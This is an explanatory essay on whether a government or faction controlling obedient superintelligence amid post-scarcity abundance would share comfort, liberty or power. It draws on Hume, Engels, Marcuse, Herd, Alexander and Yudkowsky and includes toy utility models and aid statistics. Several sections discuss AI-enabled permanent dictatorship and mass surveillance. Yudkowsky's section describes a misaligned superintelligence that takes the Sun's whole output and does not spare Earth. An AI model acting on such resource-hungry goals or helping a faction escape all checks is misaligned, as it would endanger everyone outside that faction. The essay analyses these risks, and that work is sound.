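# Would a victor with AI-made abundance be generous? Post-scarcity, repression and unchecked power

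## What the question is and what terms it needs

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Many people who build or study advanced AI expect that whoever first controls it could end up with power over everyone else. Most of the debate is about who will control it first, or whether it would obey anyone. A further question is what the winner would do with that power.

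Suppose one government has superintelligent AI systems that obey it. No other state can resist it, and no court, election or mutinous army at home can remove it. AI and robots have raised world output a thousandfold. The government needs nobody's labour, taxes or military service, so some eight billion people, including most of its own citizens, live on whatever terms it offers. How does it treat them?

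Some writers expect the victor to make everyone else rich and leave them free, because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Others reply that this wouldn't give the victor a reason to be generous, and that fear, status or ideology could lead it to keep using secret police long after shortages had ended. A third forecast falls between these two, with everyone living well but nobody allowed to object to anything important.

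### The terms

Abundance, or post-scarcity, means AI and robots produce so much that material comfort for everyone takes a tiny share of output. If output grew a thousandfold, the entire old world economy would equal 0.1 percent of the new one. An unchecked victor is a ruler, faction or state that no rival, electorate or court can restrain or remove. It might start as a dictatorship, or as a clique inside a democracy or a company.

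Obedient AI reliably does what its controller intends, whatever the controller's values. Its opposite is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. If the AI obeys, the outcome depends on what the people in charge want, so the question is about human motives. Repression means coercion by rulers, such as censorship, surveillance, imprisonment or killing, that stops people acting or speaking against the rulers' wishes. It differs from neglect: a victor who let other people go hungry but left them free to say what they liked would be ungenerous without being repressive.

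Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described one route to such a victory in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares it to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that superintelligent researchers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could be as decisive and might let the leader preemptively disable a rival's nuclear weapons. He also thinks the economy could plausibly grow by tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, output would grow a thousandfold in about 26 years.

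In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) questions the first step, asking how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should stop mattering. Those doubts bear on how likely an unchecked victor is, which is a separate question from how one would behave. The scenario assumes the victory.

### What stays scarce

An economy that grew a thousandfold would still run short of some things. Rank is the clearest example, because only one person can come first, however rich the others become. Economists call such goods positional. Particular places are also limited, since robots can build any amount of housing but not a second Jerusalem or more shoreline on Lake Como. Political control stays scarce too, because if the victor has the final say on a decision, nobody else does.

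At the largest scale, matter and energy become scarce again. Humanity now uses roughly 19 trillion watts of power. A thousand times that would equal about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is a lot for one planet but very little for a civilisation that can build in space, because the Sun puts out some twenty billion times more than even this thousandfold use. Whether this counts as plenty depends on what the victor wants. The want for food or housing is satiable, meaning that extra resources soon stop helping to meet it. A victor who wants as many monuments, experiments or copies of its own civilisation as physics allows has no such limit, so giving away any star would leave it with less of what it wants.

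### Three things a victor might grant

"Generosity" lumps together material comfort, personal liberty and a share of power, and the arguments treat them differently.

Material comfort means food, housing, medicine and the other things money buys. Providing it uses some of the victor's output, which abundance multiplies.

Personal liberty means that people can speak, worship and move about without asking permission. Allowing this has never meant giving up much economic output. A ruler who let someone print a pamphlet in 1700 lost little output but gave up some control over what happened next, and it is far from obvious that economic growth makes that loss of control smaller. Abundance helps if the ruler banned pamphlets because hungry readers might riot, but not if the ruler banned them because they were blasphemous.

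A share of power is even harder to give, because a victor bound by someone else's vote or veto is, to that extent, no longer unchecked. Shares of the resources of space are also shares of power, since over a long enough future whoever holds the stars has the means to build and defend things. But a victor with modest wants could give away whole galaxies without missing them, whereas a binding veto would constrain it as soon as someone used it.

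An argument can therefore show that a victor would provide comfort without showing that the victor would grant liberty or share power. A victor could also grant comfort and liberty but keep all the power, and people would then have liberty only as long as the victor's goodwill lasted. Philosophers who understand freedom as non-domination, meaning that no one has unchecked power over a person, would say these people are not free.

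### Older versions of the argument

The idea that plenty dissolves conflict is much older than computers. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a world in which nature gives everyone whatever they could want, without work. Nobody there would bother with property, he argued, because anyone who had something taken could reach out and get another just as good. Kindness and friendship would flourish, but nobody would ever have thought of justice, which he thought exists only because it is useful. He noted that people leave air and water in common because there is enough for all, but that in countries where water is scarce and land plentiful, they own the water and leave the land unowned. By this reasoning, abundance would shift claims of ownership to whatever was still scarce, such as the best places or the stars, rather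 than end them altogether.

In Hume's happy world, though, nobody controls the supply. A later passage comes closer to the unchecked victor. Hume supposes a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist them or make them feel the effects of its resentment. He thinks humans would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity but would not be bound by justice towards them. In his words, "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." He did not think gentleness would follow automatically. He remarked that Europeans imagined they stood in this relation to the native peoples they called Indians, and abandoned humanity as well as justice. Hume treated plenty and helplessness as separate cases, but the scenario combines them. Under his theory, the victor's compassion would be the only protection anyone has, although abundance would mean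 that compassion required very little sacrifice.

Friedrich Engels, in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), gave the argument a political form. He saw the state as an organisation through which an exploiting class holds down the people who work for it, and he thought classes arose because productivity was low. When nearly everyone has to work to produce barely more than subsistence, a small group freed from that work will run society's affairs and use its position against the rest. Engels thought modern industry could end this scarcity. With no class to hold down and no struggle for survival, "nothing more remains to be repressed", and the state dies out of its own accord.

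Engels set the condition that society as a whole take over the machines, and the scenario breaks it because an unchecked victor owns them all. He warned that when the existing state takes over the machines, it merely exploits more citizens. Yet the scenario removes the motive that mattered most to Engels, since a ruler whom robots feed and defend has no workers to exploit.

Herbert Marcuse (1955), in *Eros and Civilization*, doubted that the end of scarcity would end repression. He pointed out that the concentration camps, mass exterminations and world wars came at the height of industrial civilisation, when a free world looked materially possible, and he suggested that repression may grow more vigorous as it becomes less necessary. To explain this, he distinguished the restraint of people's drives that any civilisation needs to survive from "surplus-repression", the additional restraint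 that serves a particular group's wish to keep and improve a privileged position. Scarcity was long the excuse for both.

*Eros and Civilization* argues that as technology weakens that excuse, the established order has more reason to tighten its controls, because people might notice that they could do without it. Much of the tightening need not look like force. Marcuse thought that mass entertainment, consumer goods and even looser sexual morals could keep people obedient. He proposed to judge a society against the freedom it could provide, so the same restrictions count as heavier repression in a rich society than in a poor one.

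He used "repression" more broadly than the definition above, to include restraints that people unknowingly impose on themselves. He also based the case on Freud's theory of the instincts and did not systematically compare governments, so it is best read as a hypothesis about how domination might outlast scarcity. The case also depends on the idea that the order would dissolve if its subjects saw through it. A ruler with obedient machines might stay in power even if they did, and it is unclear whether such a ruler would still want the controls.

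### Why the question is live

The leaders of AI companies regularly justify speed, or restrictions on China, by what would happen if China won. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this case in the Washington Post in July 2024, calling control of AI the "urgent question of our time" (Ma 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He predicted that authoritarian regimes will keep a close hold on AI's scientific, health and educational benefits to cement their own power (extract in OODA Loop 2024). This is a strong claim about material comfort, because a medical discovery costs little to share. But Altman was describing regimes that still have rivals, and hoarding has an obvious use against a rival. He has kept the same framing since, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. He would meet the threat by spreading American AI to allies,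 while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts more weight on keeping advanced chips out of China.

Amodei fears mainly for liberty. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he points out that present-day autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how cruel they will be. AI would remove that restriction. It could also read the world's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. If a government also had a military lead that other countries could not counter, he thinks the result could be a "global totalitarian dictatorship". He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), because China combines skill in AI with autocracy and a working surveillance state. Democracies come second, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the usual safeguards. AI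 companies, presumably including his own, come last. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War, and he wants a coalition of democracies to hold the lead.

Most of this describes what AI would allow a dictatorship to do. Amodei relies largely on the CCP's record, including its treatment of the Uyghurs, as evidence of what a dictatorship would want to do. The CCP established that record while it had rivals abroad and dissenters at home.

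Aschenbrenner worries about power as well as liberty. He argues that a robotic army and police force, "perfectly obedient" to one leader, would end the risk of coups and popular revolts, and so could make a dictatorship permanent for the first time. He says he does not know which values are right, his own side's included, and wants a world that can still correct its mistakes. He admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions and that, even with superintelligence, it might leave other countries alone, but he would not count on that. He also writes that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it, which would apply to Americans too.

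Critics have attacked that gap. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery separates three fears that people conflate: that China would overthrow Western governments, that its prestige would draw other countries towards its model, and that it would merely make itself impossible to overthrow. Only the first resembles the scenario, and he finds little in China's history to support it, noting that China has a single foreign military base and no tradition of ideological crusades overseas. He concedes that one could have said similar things about the United States in 1895. A commenter replied that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence would obviously take over the world if doing so were easy and nearly free. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Amodei's position strange because Amodei himself says that the Chinese people would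 be the most likely victims.

Events in 2026 have made this question more pressing. In August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify, had reached frontier-level performance. The same month, analysts warned in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the two countries' AI race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

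That warning points to a comparison that the case for racing often skips. Hurrying leaves less time to make sure the AI obeys anyone, and Aschenbrenner himself says that a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. So some critics ask whether any human victor, Chinese or American, could really be as bad as misaligned AI. The answer changes what a sensible government should do, as a toy calculation with invented numbers shows. Let victory by one's own side be worth 1, misaligned AI 0, and victory by the rival some value *v*. Suppose that going slowly carries a 10 percent chance of misaligned AI and, if the AI does obey, a 40 percent chance that the rival wins. Racing raises the first figure to 20 percent and cuts the second to 10. The expected values are then:

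- going slowly: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*) = 0.54 + 0.36*v*
- racing: 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1*v*) = 0.72 + 0.08*v*

Racing is the better choice only if *v* is below about 0.64. Someone who expects the rival to leave everyone rich and mostly free might put *v* at 0.9 and would go slowly, while someone who expects a permanent police state might put it at 0.2 and would race. *v* could even be negative if the victor tormented people for pleasure or doctrine.

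## The case that generosity becomes nearly free

Some people would put *v*, the value of a rival's victory, close to 1. In 2026, Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, gave one of the fullest arguments for this. He concluded that past rulers made so many people suffer mainly because of greed, competition and incompetence. They took what others had, fought off competitors, or gave ruinous orders because nobody dared to tell them the facts. An unchecked victor with obedient superintelligence would have no competitors, very good advice and no need to take anything from anyone. How it treated people would then depend entirely on what it wanted, and Herd thinks most people, including powerful ones, wish strangers at least slightly well. He also expects secure power to make people kinder over time, but the argument that generosity would require little sacrifice doesn't depend on that.

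### Why past rulers were cruel

Herd's main example is Russian serfdom in its last decades. Nobles lived on the labour and dues of the peasants they owned, so freeing those peasants would have impoverished them, and even lowering the dues would have reduced their income. On Herd's reading, the nobles were selfish but seldom sadistic, and some of the worst abuses came when an owner close to ruin squeezed his peasants harder to save his own family. He infers that the nobles cared a little about their serfs' welfare. If so, their behaviour is poor evidence of how they would have treated the serfs if generosity had cost them nothing.

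Herd says he learned about serfdom by asking AI models, so his account needs checking against people who have studied it. They mostly support what he says about the economics. The historian David Moon explains that serfs could not leave a noble's estate without permission and owed the owner labour, cash or produce in return for the use of land. *The Abolition of Serfdom in Russia* gives figures of around 22 million serfs and 100,000 noble owners at the time of the 1861 reform, or about 220 serfs per owner. Dmitrii Kofanov, who studies the economics of serfdom, writes that its purpose was to seize part of the peasants' output by force, and that the state hunted down those who ran away. Much of the coercion therefore existed to make people work. That motive mattered most to Engels, and robots would remove it, so the argument gives some reason to expect liberty as well as comfort.

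It is harder to confirm that sadism was rare. Owners had wide judicial powers over their serfs and could sell them with or without land, so a serf with a cruel owner had few places to complain. Daria Saltykova, a Moscow noblewoman, tortured serfs for years while officials ignored the complaints against her, and a court finally convicted her in 1768 of killing 38 of them. Her case was extreme, but the historian Tracy Dennison found that landlords ran their estates in widely different ways, some of them highly coercive. Soil and markets may explain part of that variation. The owner's character probably explains some too, and an unchecked victor's character would matter a great deal more.

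The Congo fits Herd's account better. Leopold II of Belgium ruled it as his private property from 1885 to 1908, and his agents took hostages and mutilated villagers to make them collect rubber. He did this because rubber was valuable and collecting it took a lot of labour. Herd says much the same about the destruction of Native American peoples, whose land the United States wanted. Land is a slightly weaker example, because particular places stay scarce even when goods are abundant.

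Herd's example of incompetence is the "Ryazan miracle". In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a region south-east of Moscow, promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple its meat production in a year. To get near the target, he slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years, and he killed himself in disgrace in 1960. The fraud helped neither him nor Khrushchev, and an obedient AI that could count livestock would have prevented it.

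Herd thinks Mao Zedong's campaign against sparrows had a similar cause. In 1958 Mao had the Chinese kill the birds because they ate grain. But sparrows also ate insects, which then multiplied and damaged the crops, adding to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Herd estimates that famines due to bad management killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice did. He grants that the figure depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler did not want but was willing to accept.

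Those accepted deaths are a problem for the argument. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote to Mao about the failings of the Great Leap Forward, the campaign behind the famine. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign. Better information helps less when a ruler has tied his reputation to a policy than when he wants to know the truth. Herd could reply that Mao was defending his position within the party, which an unchecked victor would not need to do. That seems partly right, but many people dislike admitting a mistake even when they have nothing to fear.

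### How little kindness it would take

Even if most rulers care slightly about other people, optimists still have to show that caring slightly is enough. The usual argument, often made in online discussions of AI, assumes that AI will create enormous wealth and that at least some people are at least slightly altruistic. Some of those people will probably hold much of the wealth, and they would rather give up a tiny fraction of it than allow the worst humanitarian disaster in history when they could easily stop it. The giver could be a very generous person with a modest fortune or a mostly selfish one with a vast fortune. One version puts the sacrifice at a millionth of the giver's wealth, which only an extraordinarily callous person would refuse to give.

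Whether a millionth is enough depends on how large the economy becomes. The world now produces a little over $110 trillion a year. If output grew a thousandfold, a millionth of it would be about $110 billion, or $14 a year for each of eight billion people. Output would have to grow a millionfold for a millionth of it to match today's total, which would take about 53 years at 30 percent annual growth. After only thousandfold growth, matching today's total would take a thousandth of output, which is still a very small share.

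Concentrated power weakens the argument in another way. The argument relies on there being many rich people, so that at least one of them is kind. Suppose, for illustration, that one powerful person in ten would make the gift. If twenty such people each controlled a share of the wealth, and their characters were independent, the chance that at least one would give is 88 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single ruler. Herd would answer that one in ten is far too low. He notes that the average person gives little to strangers but few people give exactly nothing, and he thinks most people now in positions of power would produce good results.

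### A moon for everyone

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined Google using AI to take over the world. He asked how bad a ruler its co-founder Larry Page would be if he had a superintelligent adviser and scarcity had ended. Alexander said he would prefer constitutional government, but he thought rule by Page would be far less bad than human extinction, which he expected if people built superintelligence carelessly. He even said that if Dr. Evil managed to control the first superintelligence, people should weep with joy, because it would mean that somebody could control it.

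He returned to the subject at the start of 2026 in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the title he mocks a fear then common among well-off people in Silicon Valley, that AI would soon make labour worthless and trap anyone without a fortune in a "permanent underclass". Alexander thinks AI will most likely bring either annihilation or abundance for everyone, with only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities that end in oligarch capture" between them. He argues that his readers would be fine even under oligarch capture, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so at worst they would own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He advises them to stop chasing money and do something that future historians will be glad to remember.

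Many readers disliked the joke about Amodei, and Alexander restated the argument plainly in *Open Thread 415*. If AI makes the economy grow a hundredfold, roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, then $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Someone with no savings could stay as well off as today if charity and government together redistributed 1 percent of all wealth. If the economy grows a millionfold, as it might if people settled the solar system, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. Many of the people getting rich from AI say they want to give money away, so Alexander expects the world to redistribute enough.

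The 25 percent comes from taxes, and nobody can tax an unchecked victor without its consent, so only the charitable habit behind the 2 percent is sure to carry over. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 2 percent of it would still be twice the size of the present economy, which supports Alexander's argument. But much American charity goes to churches, universities and hospitals, and little of it goes abroad. A victor with the same habits might fund many opera houses before it helped farmers in Malawi. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that in such a world politics and law alone would set everyone's income.

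The $25,000 in shares is less secure still. *On Owning Galaxies*, a critique of Alexander and others who expect wealth to survive superintelligence, points out that property lasts only while someone with enough power enforces it. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold. If the head of an AI company had made the AI obey him personally, he would be unlikely to step down just because the board had the legal right to dismiss him. Alexander replied that this was one possible future among several. He thinks a well-behaved AI would probably follow its company's published rules, and that a chief executive could not rewrite them without his staff noticing and objecting. Money might then survive because the people in charge would already be rich and have little reason to abolish it.

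This forecast is reasonable, but it depends on the claim that no unchecked victor would appear. Alexander is optimistic about material comfort, but in the same open thread he calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny oligarchy serious concerns, and says they threaten democracy and freedom more than they threaten anyone's standard of living.

### When more wealth leads to more giving

All these arguments assume that a richer victor would give more. A small model helps us see when that is true. The victor has *R* units of wealth, keeps *c* for its own use and gives *g* to everyone else, so *c* + *g* = *R*. It chooses the split that satisfies it most. The number *a* is the weight it puts on other people.

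Suppose first that the victor's own wants are satiable, while it values giving to others without limit. Let its satisfaction be −1/*c* + *a·g*, where *c* is what it keeps and *g* is what it gives away. The term −1/*c* rises quickly and then flattens out, from −1 with one unit to −0.001 with a thousand, and never rises above zero. An extra unit for itself adds 1/*c*², and an extra unit for others always adds *a*. The victor therefore keeps everything until the two are equal, at *c* = 1/√*a*, and gives away the rest.

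Let *a* be one millionth. A victor living on a single unit would then value one more unit for itself a million times as much as a unit for others. This victor sounds very selfish, and with 500 units it gives nothing. But it never wants more than 1,000 units for itself, so with a million it gives away 999,000, or 99.9 percent, although its character hasn't changed. If *a* were a million times smaller again, the victor would keep no more than a million units and give away the rest. This is the optimists' best result, because it means that any altruism above zero makes the victor generous once the economy is large enough.

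But the result depends a good deal on how quickly the victor's own wants level off. If its satisfaction from its own wealth grew with the logarithm of *c*, it would keep a million units before giving any away. If its satisfaction grew with the square root, it would keep 250 billion. Wealth brings diminishing returns in all three versions, but a victor with a million units would give away nearly everything in one of them and nothing in the other two.

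Now suppose both wants flatten at the same rate, so that satisfaction is log *c* + *a* log *g*. The victor then does best by setting *g* to *a* times *c*, which gives away a share of *a*/(1 + *a*). If *a* is 0.01, the victor gives about 1 percent whether it has 500 units or a billion. After thousandfold growth, that 1 percent would be nearly ten times everything the world produces today. People could live very well on that while the victor kept 99 percent of everything.

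For some wants, each extra unit adds as much satisfaction as the last. Suppose the victor's satisfaction is *c* + *a·g*, where *c* is what it keeps, *g* is what it gives, and *a* is below 1. A unit kept is then always worth more to it than a unit given, so it gives nothing whether it has 500 units or 500 trillion. This is true even if *a* is 0.9, so the victor need not be unusually cold.

The last possibility is that *a* is negative, so the victor wants other people to suffer. It will give nothing and may spend resources on harming them, which the model can treat as a negative gift. Suppose *a* is minus one millionth and the victor has the satiable wants of the first example. With 500 units, it spends everything on itself and harms no one. With a million, it keeps 1,000 and spends 999,000 on cruelty. Once its own wants are met, slight malice is enough to direct the rest toward harm, just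 as slight kindness was enough to direct it toward gifts.

| Victor's wants | Satisfaction | Given when *R* is 500 | Given when *R* is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable for itself, endless for others (*a* = 0.000001) | −1/*c* + *a·g* | 0 | 999,000 |
| Flattening equally for both (*a* = 0.01) | log *c* + *a* log *g* | about 5 | about 9,900 |
| Endless for both (*a* below 1) | *c* + *a·g* | 0 | 0 |
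| Satiable for itself, malicious (*a* = −0.000001) | −1/*c* + *a·g* | 0 | 0, with 999,000 spent on harm |

Another variation may be closer to what optimists mean when they call generosity nearly free. The victor might not want endless good for others, but simply prefer a world where nobody is poor and be willing to pay a little for it. Let one unit stand for the whole of today's world output, and suppose that giving everyone a comfortable life costs one unit. If the victor's satisfaction follows the logarithm of its wealth, the gift lowers that satisfaction by about 0.1 when it has 10 units, 0.001 when it has 1,000 and a millionth when it has a million. A victor that values ending poverty at only 0.01 would therefore refuse at 10 units and give at 1,000. But if its satisfaction rises by one with every unit of wealth, the gift always lowers it by one, and the victor would refuse even when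 the gift is a trivial share of its wealth.

Real people have several kinds of want at once. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world, gives an example in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). The world holds $100 trillion, and people quickly get enough food, shelter and ordinary luxuries. They also have two wants that don't weaken however much they spend on them. One is for something only they value, such as simulated copies of themselves. The other, five billion times weaker, is for something everybody values, such as new civilisations full of happy people. A sole ruler with these wants spends $400 on ordinary comforts and every remaining dollar on copies of itself. Because a sole ruler spends everything beyond those comforts on its strongest endless want, other people benefit only if that want is altruistic.

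A large group with the same wants can do better. If ten billion people share the money equally and can agree to tax themselves, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars to the thing they all value. They put $99 trillion into it and keep $1 trillion for ordinary comforts. Without that agreement, they spend nothing on it. Forethought thinks people may well value their private wants only a few thousand times as much as the shared ones. In that case, a ruling party of ten thousand members might vote for generosity that no member would choose alone, while a dictator would have nobody to make that bargain with.

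The opposite can also happen. In another of Forethought's examples, each person's private wants have a fixed ceiling. A lone ruler satisfies only their own wants and gives away the rest, while a large group may satisfy every member's wants before it gives anything. The lone ruler therefore leaves slightly more for others.

### Which wants the optimists have in mind

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, discusses the version of the argument in which people's private wants can be satisfied but their altruistic ones can't. They think it gives good reason to expect a larger share of wealth to go to altruistic ends in future, but not that most of it will, because some private wants may have no limit. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or always want more shrines to their own image. In *Will morally motivated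 actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill imagines rulers who collect galaxies "like stamps". He also says that a surprising number of people he talks to think a world under one ruler would have quite a good chance of ending up close to the best possible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point to how billionaires behave now. Billionaires own around $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 percent, they could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that income. The giving figure is rough. According to a footnote in *Convergence and Compromise*, it is based partly on an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. The footnote attributes a quarter of that to billionaires because they hold about a quarter of the group's wealth. Billionaires also reinvest most of their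 income, so gifts may make up 20 to 50 percent of what they spend.

These numbers look more like billionaires giving a fixed share than giving away everything above some limit. They don't settle the matter, because some billionaires plan to give later, and most still have businesses to defend against competitors. Billionaires might also still have private wants they can't afford, although it is hard to think of what several billion dollars can't buy for one household. Forethought's later paper finds a similar pattern among ordinary donors, who rarely give more when they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar. We would expect this if people set aside a fixed portion for others and don't think much about what it buys.

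Alexander's argument needs only such a fixed share, because he assumes that people will keep giving at present rates while economic growth increases the amount they give. His forecast of comfort is fairly robust because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming more generous as they get richer. The argument that a millionth would suffice works the same way, but its much smaller share requires a much larger economy. Both arguments fail if the victor's wants for itself never level off and outweigh its concern for others.

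Herd assumes private wants are limited. He asks how many galaxies one person could enjoy, and expects a typical ruler to keep a lot of resources for pet projects and use the rest for the good of others. The pet projects are the weak point in this argument, because a ruler whose project had no natural end might never give the rest away. Herd doubts that anyone would stick to such a narrow plan for centuries.

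Herd does not assume that every ruler's *a* is positive. He estimates a 1 to 10 percent chance that each of the people most likely to win control of superintelligence is truly horrible, with extreme sadism or lack of empathy, and says the uncertainty is large. People would be safer if such a ruler were poor.

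## The case that wealth alone gives no one a reason to give

The optimists' case works only if the victor wants, at least slightly, something good for other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants an international treaty against building superintelligence, thinks many people forget this condition when they discuss future wealth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he answered enthusiasts for rapid AI progress, who commonly claimed that the solar system is so large that superintelligent AIs would have no use for the Earth and would leave it alone.

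Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell of solar collectors. To keep the Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap for sunlight. The Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would give up that share of its energy. Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky made the argument, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI wouldn't give up the sunlight just because it could easily spare it.

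Humanity could buy its sunlight from the AI only if it could use the light to make something the AI valued more than whatever the AI could make with it. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes most of the buns and Sylvania most of the hot dogs, they can eat the same meals for 25 and 45 hours of work. But Ricardo assumed that the Sylvanians would go on existing. If Freedonia could put its own workers on Sylvania's land, it would get Sylvania's meals for 26 hours of work and have no Sylvanians to feed. Horses were replaced in this way once cars could do their work, because their labour was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

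Several readers objected that Arnault does give to charity. One put his donations at around $100 million, which is about 0.06 percent of $170 billion. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't calling Arnault a miser. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to and very little on his $170 billion. The same is true of an AI that cares about people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that wanted to keep them alive could do so even in a far smaller solar system.

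### What changes when the victor is human

Yudkowsky's argument assumes AIs with no concern for people, whereas most human victors would have at least a little. His logical point still holds, because a human victor also needs a reason to give, and a larger fortune doesn't supply one. But if the victor already has a weak reason, a larger fortune can make it strong enough to act on, as in the previous section's model.

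Two of the readers' objections also become stronger when the victor is human. The first is that Arnault has too many possible claimants, since sending $77 to everyone alive would cost about $616 billion, more than three times his fortune, whereas the victor would be asked to spare only one Earth. The second is that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has. Most people think taking a stranger's house is much worse than failing to buy her one, a distinction that would not matter to an indifferent AI. One commenter expected that the real Arnault would agree if people asked him to let them keep what was already theirs.

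That distinction helps some people more than others. A victor can respect personal liberty and existing property just by leaving people alone. But AI would have made most people's labour worthless, so anyone who had lived on wages would need the victor to give them something. A victor with ordinary scruples might let a farmer keep her land but do nothing for an unemployed clerk who rents.

A victor who cares only slightly about others also tends to do the least that will satisfy that concern. One commenter pointed out that an AI willing to pay a dollar for your survival will let you die if food and air cost two. Abundance makes that outcome less likely. Another noted that a mind which cared a little about people might store them as software, because this would use far fewer resources than preserving the physical Earth. A human victor would probably understand why people might object to that.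 But a victor who only wants to avoid feeling guilty about starvation can do so by giving people rations and a small room.

### Projects that never have enough

A victor might care about other people and still prefer to use everything for something else. Yudkowsky relies on a similar idea to explain why an AI would take all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. He argues that companies train AIs to be persistent because persistent AIs solve harder problems and make more money. He also expects a trained AI to end up with many different goals. If it could always serve even one of them slightly better with "one more erg of energy", a tiny amount, it would want the whole Sun.

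He thinks this applies to people more than they realise. An easygoing friend who seems to want only a pleasant life has never been offered the universe, so we don't know what he would do with it. Yudkowsky remarks that some people retire after making a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep pursuing more.

A human victor who wanted to fill space with monuments or descendants would be in the same position. Economic growth wouldn't make giving less of a sacrifice, because technology that reduces the energy needed to produce a gift also lets the victor build more monuments with the same amount of energy.

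The project need not be selfish. Suppose the victor wants as many happy people as possible and can support each of them on 100 watts. The sunlight that reaches the Earth would then be enough for about 1.7 quadrillion people, some 200,000 times the present population. A victor who took this aim literally might think it wasteful, even wrong, to leave all that sunlight to the eight billion people alive today.

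Herd doubts that anyone would stick to one narrow plan for centuries, but a victor with obedient AI wouldn't have to. Yudkowsky points out that even a very lazy person might build hard-working genies, because that could be the laziest thing to do. A victor could order its machines to build shrines on every planet they reached, then lose interest and never cancel the order.

How bad this would be for everyone else depends on what they ask for. A project that used the Sun's whole output would lose only about one part in 2.2 billion of it by leaving the Earth its sunlight. Most people with grand ambitions would surely accept that loss to avoid killing everyone they had ever met. They would have much less reason to give up half the galaxy, since that would leave them able to build only half of what they wanted there. The argument from unlimited projects is therefore a strong reason to doubt that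 a victor would share the stars, but a fairly weak reason to doubt that it would leave people on Earth alone, unless the victor would accept no loss to the project at all.

### What rich countries give

The argument so far is theoretical, but rich countries and rich people already face a mild version of the victor's choice. They could help others while giving up little, and we can see how often they do.

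The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tracks government aid to poorer ones. According to its *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the OECD's main group of donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025. This was 0.26 percent of their combined national income, down from 0.34 percent in 2024. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 percent. After adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1 percent, the largest annual drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent and accounted for three-quarters of the fall.

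The donors are still cutting aid. In *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), the OECD expects it to fall by another 6.9 percent in 2026. On a slightly different measure, that would take aid from 0.25 percent of national income in 2025 to 0.23 percent. Some of the deepest cuts are to health. The OECD expects aid for malaria control, one of the cheapest known ways to save a life, to be as much as 60 percent lower in 2026 than in 2024.

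The donors cut aid although they had not become poorer. Economic growth was 1.7 percent in 2025, and the OECD calculates that aid would have risen by 1.4 percent in 2026 if donors had kept giving the same share of their income. It says the cuts "reflect policy choices", although it also mentions pressure on budgets. Governments wanted other things more, especially defence. *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, links the aid cuts to military spending in its title.

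A victor with no rivals wouldn't need to spend more on defence, but it might also lose some of its reasons to give, because countries give aid partly to support allies against rivals. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in aid from the OECD donors and the EU institutions in 2025, while all of sub-Saharan Africa received $29.2 billion.

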